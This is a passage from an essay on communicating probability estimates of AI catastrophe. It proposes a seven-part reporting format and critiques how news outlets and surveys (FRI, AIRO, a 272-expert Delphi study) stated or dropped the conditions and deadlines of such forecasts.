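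Only 6% of the volunteers' ranges for the four main terms fell entirely within the official ones without the table, compared with 14% with it. For "very likely", the shares were 3% and 6%. The test was strict, and some of the sentences were needlessly hard, such as one stating that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Still, definitions that readers had to look up helped them little.

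Putting numbers next to the words worked better. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Readers of every language took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their answers came closer to the official meaning and varied less between languages. In a reanalysis of the British and Australian answers, redefining the words to match everyday use also raised agreement, but only from 26% to about 40%.

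People don't always follow reporting rules. Janzwood (2020) points out in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had left its framework unchanged since 2010 despite criticism that its authors applied it inconsistently.

Forecasters may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments on how admitting uncertainty affects trust, with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a fact such as an unemployment figure lowered trust only slightly. Stating in words that the figure was uncertain tended to lower it more. But statisticians can measure unemployment, so the result may not hold for a forecast that rests on one person's judgement.

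### A minimum format

A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret a forecast of AI risk.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Event | What would have to happen, and whether anyone could survive it |
| Horizon | The year by which it would happen |
| Condition | What the forecaster assumes, especially about safeguards and laws |
| Judgement | Who made the forecast, and whether they calculated it or guessed |
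| Statistic and spread | For a group: mean or median, how many people answered, and how far apart they were |
| Date | When the forecaster gave the figure |
| Source | A link to the original words |

A reporter should write "no condition" only when a figure is known to be an overall probability. If it is unclear whether the figure depends on a condition, the reporter should write that the forecaster didn't say.

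Forecasters have the most to do, since only they know what they meant. They should put the number, event, time horizon and condition in one sentence that reporters can copy. In the trial of press releases, journalists kept a caution far more often when it was part of the main claim than when it was a separate caveat. Forecasters should also state which precautions they assume will be taken, much as forensic experts must list the information behind their conclusions.

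Journalists should keep words like "more than", replace "the next decade" with a specific year, and link to the original. In an interview, they can ask, "What are you assuming governments will do?" They shouldn't supply their own answer, as Maxwell did with "without proper safeguards".

Before citing an estimate to support a law, officials should ask the forecaster for the probability of catastrophe with and without the law. If they cite an overall figure anyway, they should include its date and the period it covers, because a bill may be under consideration for years.

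### Three sentences rewritten

Each of these rewrites is under 40 words.

| Earlier version | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Shendruk: a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030" | Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans by September 2036 above 10%. He didn't say what safeguards he assumed. |
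| Center for Humane Technology: half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because they cannot control AI | Half of the 162 researchers who answered one 2022 AI Impacts question gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. The question set no deadline. |
| Sanders's data centre bill: Hinton gives AI a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity | In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. He had earlier put his own impression above 50%, before weighing other people's views. |

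The second rewrite leaves out the survey's 17% response rate, which belongs in the sentence after it. The third uses a remark with a known date and time horizon, though Sanders's staff may have had a different remark in mind. A senator reading it still wouldn't learn what Hinton assumed about regulation.

A headline has room for only part of a forecast. "Anthropic researcher sees over 10% chance AI kills all humans by 2036" gives the event, minimum probability and deadline in 12 words, but leaves out that the assumptions are unknown. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) is about as long and gets the deadline wrong. The full headline is a question about whether to invest in a pension, a decision the six-year error might affect.

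Conditional forecasts are harder to shorten. In November 2026 Christiano said in a lecture that developing AI as quickly as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year, AI misalignment would stop people living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage. Wilkins (2026) quotes both remarks in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, but the opening sentence merges them into a coin toss over "the next year or so" and leaves out the condition that AI is developed as quickly as possible.

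The headline "Rushing AI means coin-flip odds of takeover, OpenAI board member warns" would have kept the condition in two words, "Rushing AI." If the condition doesn't fit in a headline, the editor should leave out the number too, because readers will assume that a percentage on its own is the overall risk.

### The June 2026 timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more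 than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050. The superforecasters' figures were 80% and 2047.

Multiplying the experts' dates by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
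| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but it shows that 2050 is too early to be the experts' overall median.

The institute states in the text that the 2050 median assumes AGI will arrive before 2100, but the heading above it reads "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A journalist who copied the heading would drop the condition without misreading anything. A footnote in the same post defines AGI as outperforming "the top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile. An accurate sentence would be: "In spring 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050."

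### Forecasts of smaller harms

The project Harford described as the work of AI forecasters is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the same institute launched in September. Four leading AI models each estimate the probability of various disasters, and AIRO reports the median (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). On 10 September, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

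The launch post provides nearly everything in the minimum format, including the spread, which for 2050 was 1.5% to 7.5% across the four models. The date is essential because the dashboard described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs every week. Harford gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, not 6%. He may have seen a later update or made a mistake, and a date beside his number would have helped readers tell which.

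The same launch post defines its own events carefully but starts by misreporting someone else's forecast. It attributes a 25% chance of "human extinction" to Dario Amodei, but in the Axios report it links to, he said things could go "really, really badly".

AIRO also covers smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The "or" is important because a cyberattack could pass that threshold without killing anyone. The institute warns that these estimates "are not forecasts of deaths alone".

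People will be able to check some of these forecasts within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the human panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. They gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which makes the chance by then about 31%. Many such questions would give forecasters a track record, though only on smaller harms.

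That survey also shows how much a condition can change a figure. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100. Their median was 5% with no assumption about the speed of AI progress, 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. A reporter could quote any of the three accurately, but only by also stating what it assumes, if anything, about speed.

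AIRO also publishes conditional forecasts. Its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, if AI capabilities six months later were at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Readers therefore have less reason to trust the 1.42 figure than AIRO's performance on ordinary questions might suggest.

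### The survey of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to lead to a catastrophe by September 2030. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

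The abstract states the conditions for the estimates. Under "business as usual", where organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no further AI-specific precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. The paper's conclusion repeats the figure of 18 without mentioning that it assumes business as usual.

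A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind when they answered. The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one, and it is wrong to attribute the estimate for any single risk to all 272 experts.

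Readers could also combine the 18 risks incorrectly by treating them as independent. If each had exactly a 10% chance, they would calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe as 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The researchers warn in a footnote that they didn't ask about this combined risk and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Only some summaries kept the condition. A press release from the University of Queensland (2026) includes it as "Unless something changes", but also uses "If no action is taken", which sounds like a world without even today's precautions. On the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* omits the condition from the main takeaway but adds "Under current trajectories" in the line below.

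Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do "mass harm that could kill millions" over the "next five years". The opening sentence omits the forecast's condition, which appears only later in the article. It also leaves out financial losses, so a disaster that cost $100 billion and killed nobody seems to have become one that could kill millions. The article came out in July 2026, so its "next five years" end ten months after the experts' deadline.

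Axios reports that the chances of the five worst harms stayed above 10% even with precautions. But the figure for competitive dynamics, meaning companies or countries racing to release AI, fell from 16.6% to 7%. False information isn't among the five risks that stayed above 10% either.

### Objections to the format

The rewrites take 35 to 37 words each, several times as many as "10% chance AI kills us all", and a blunt sentence will usually spread more widely. But a news article has room for one full sentence, and later mentions can be shorter. Moving the details to a separate page would save space, but the IPCC experiments suggest that it would lose most of the benefit.

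Shendruk's objection, that a number makes a guess sound scientific, is harder to answer. Adding a date, a condition and a link could make the guess sound even more scientific. IPCC reports have a similar problem. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the IPCC calculates likelihoods with two different kinds of statistics, so the same word doesn't always describe the same kind of probability. A standard format for AI forecasts could likewise present Hinton's gut feeling and the output of a model as though they were comparable. Stating how the forecaster arrived at the number reduces this risk, but may not remove it.

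Some sources won't fill in all seven fields. Hinton calls such numbers "gut feelings", and a researcher posting on X has no reason to provide the details. Journalists can still use the format by marking what is missing, which gives readers more information than a guess at what the source meant. Institutions can also respond to criticism, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it revised an earlier report on its expert panel after readers showed that it had misdescribed what a question measured.

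A range can prevent false precision, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer ranges to words when there is enough information, but a range alone doesn't identify the event or the condition. Hinton, for example, used the same 10–20% for AI taking control and for human extinction. Ranges also measure different things. AIRO's 1.5% to 7.5% is the spread among four models' estimates. The Delphi study's range of 16.9% to 26.4%, around its 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, describes the uncertainty in the experts' average, and individual experts' estimates could be much further apart.

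### Testing the format on AI forecasts

None of these studies establishes that the minimum format would work for AI. The IPCC experiments used statements about the climate, and van der Bles and colleagues used facts that statisticians can measure. The survey in which the public's estimate of extinction risk fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million tested how people produce a number, not how well they understand someone else's.

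A direct test would start with a forecaster's written statement of exactly what an estimate means. Researchers would randomly assign readers to see a bare percentage, a range, a full sentence with the condition, or a bare percentage followed by a separate caveat. They would ask these readers what has to happen, by when, and whether the figure still applies if governments restrict AI. Another group would read the warning without any number. By asking everyone how much evidence they thought the forecaster had, researchers could find out whether the full format makes guesses seem better supported than they are.

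The test should measure how well participants pass on a forecast as well as how well they understand it. Participants should write a headline and a short summary for someone else, who would then answer the same questions. Working journalists and legislative staff should take part because they do most of the retelling that matters. If half of the summaries normally kept the forecast's condition, and the new format raised that to 60%, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
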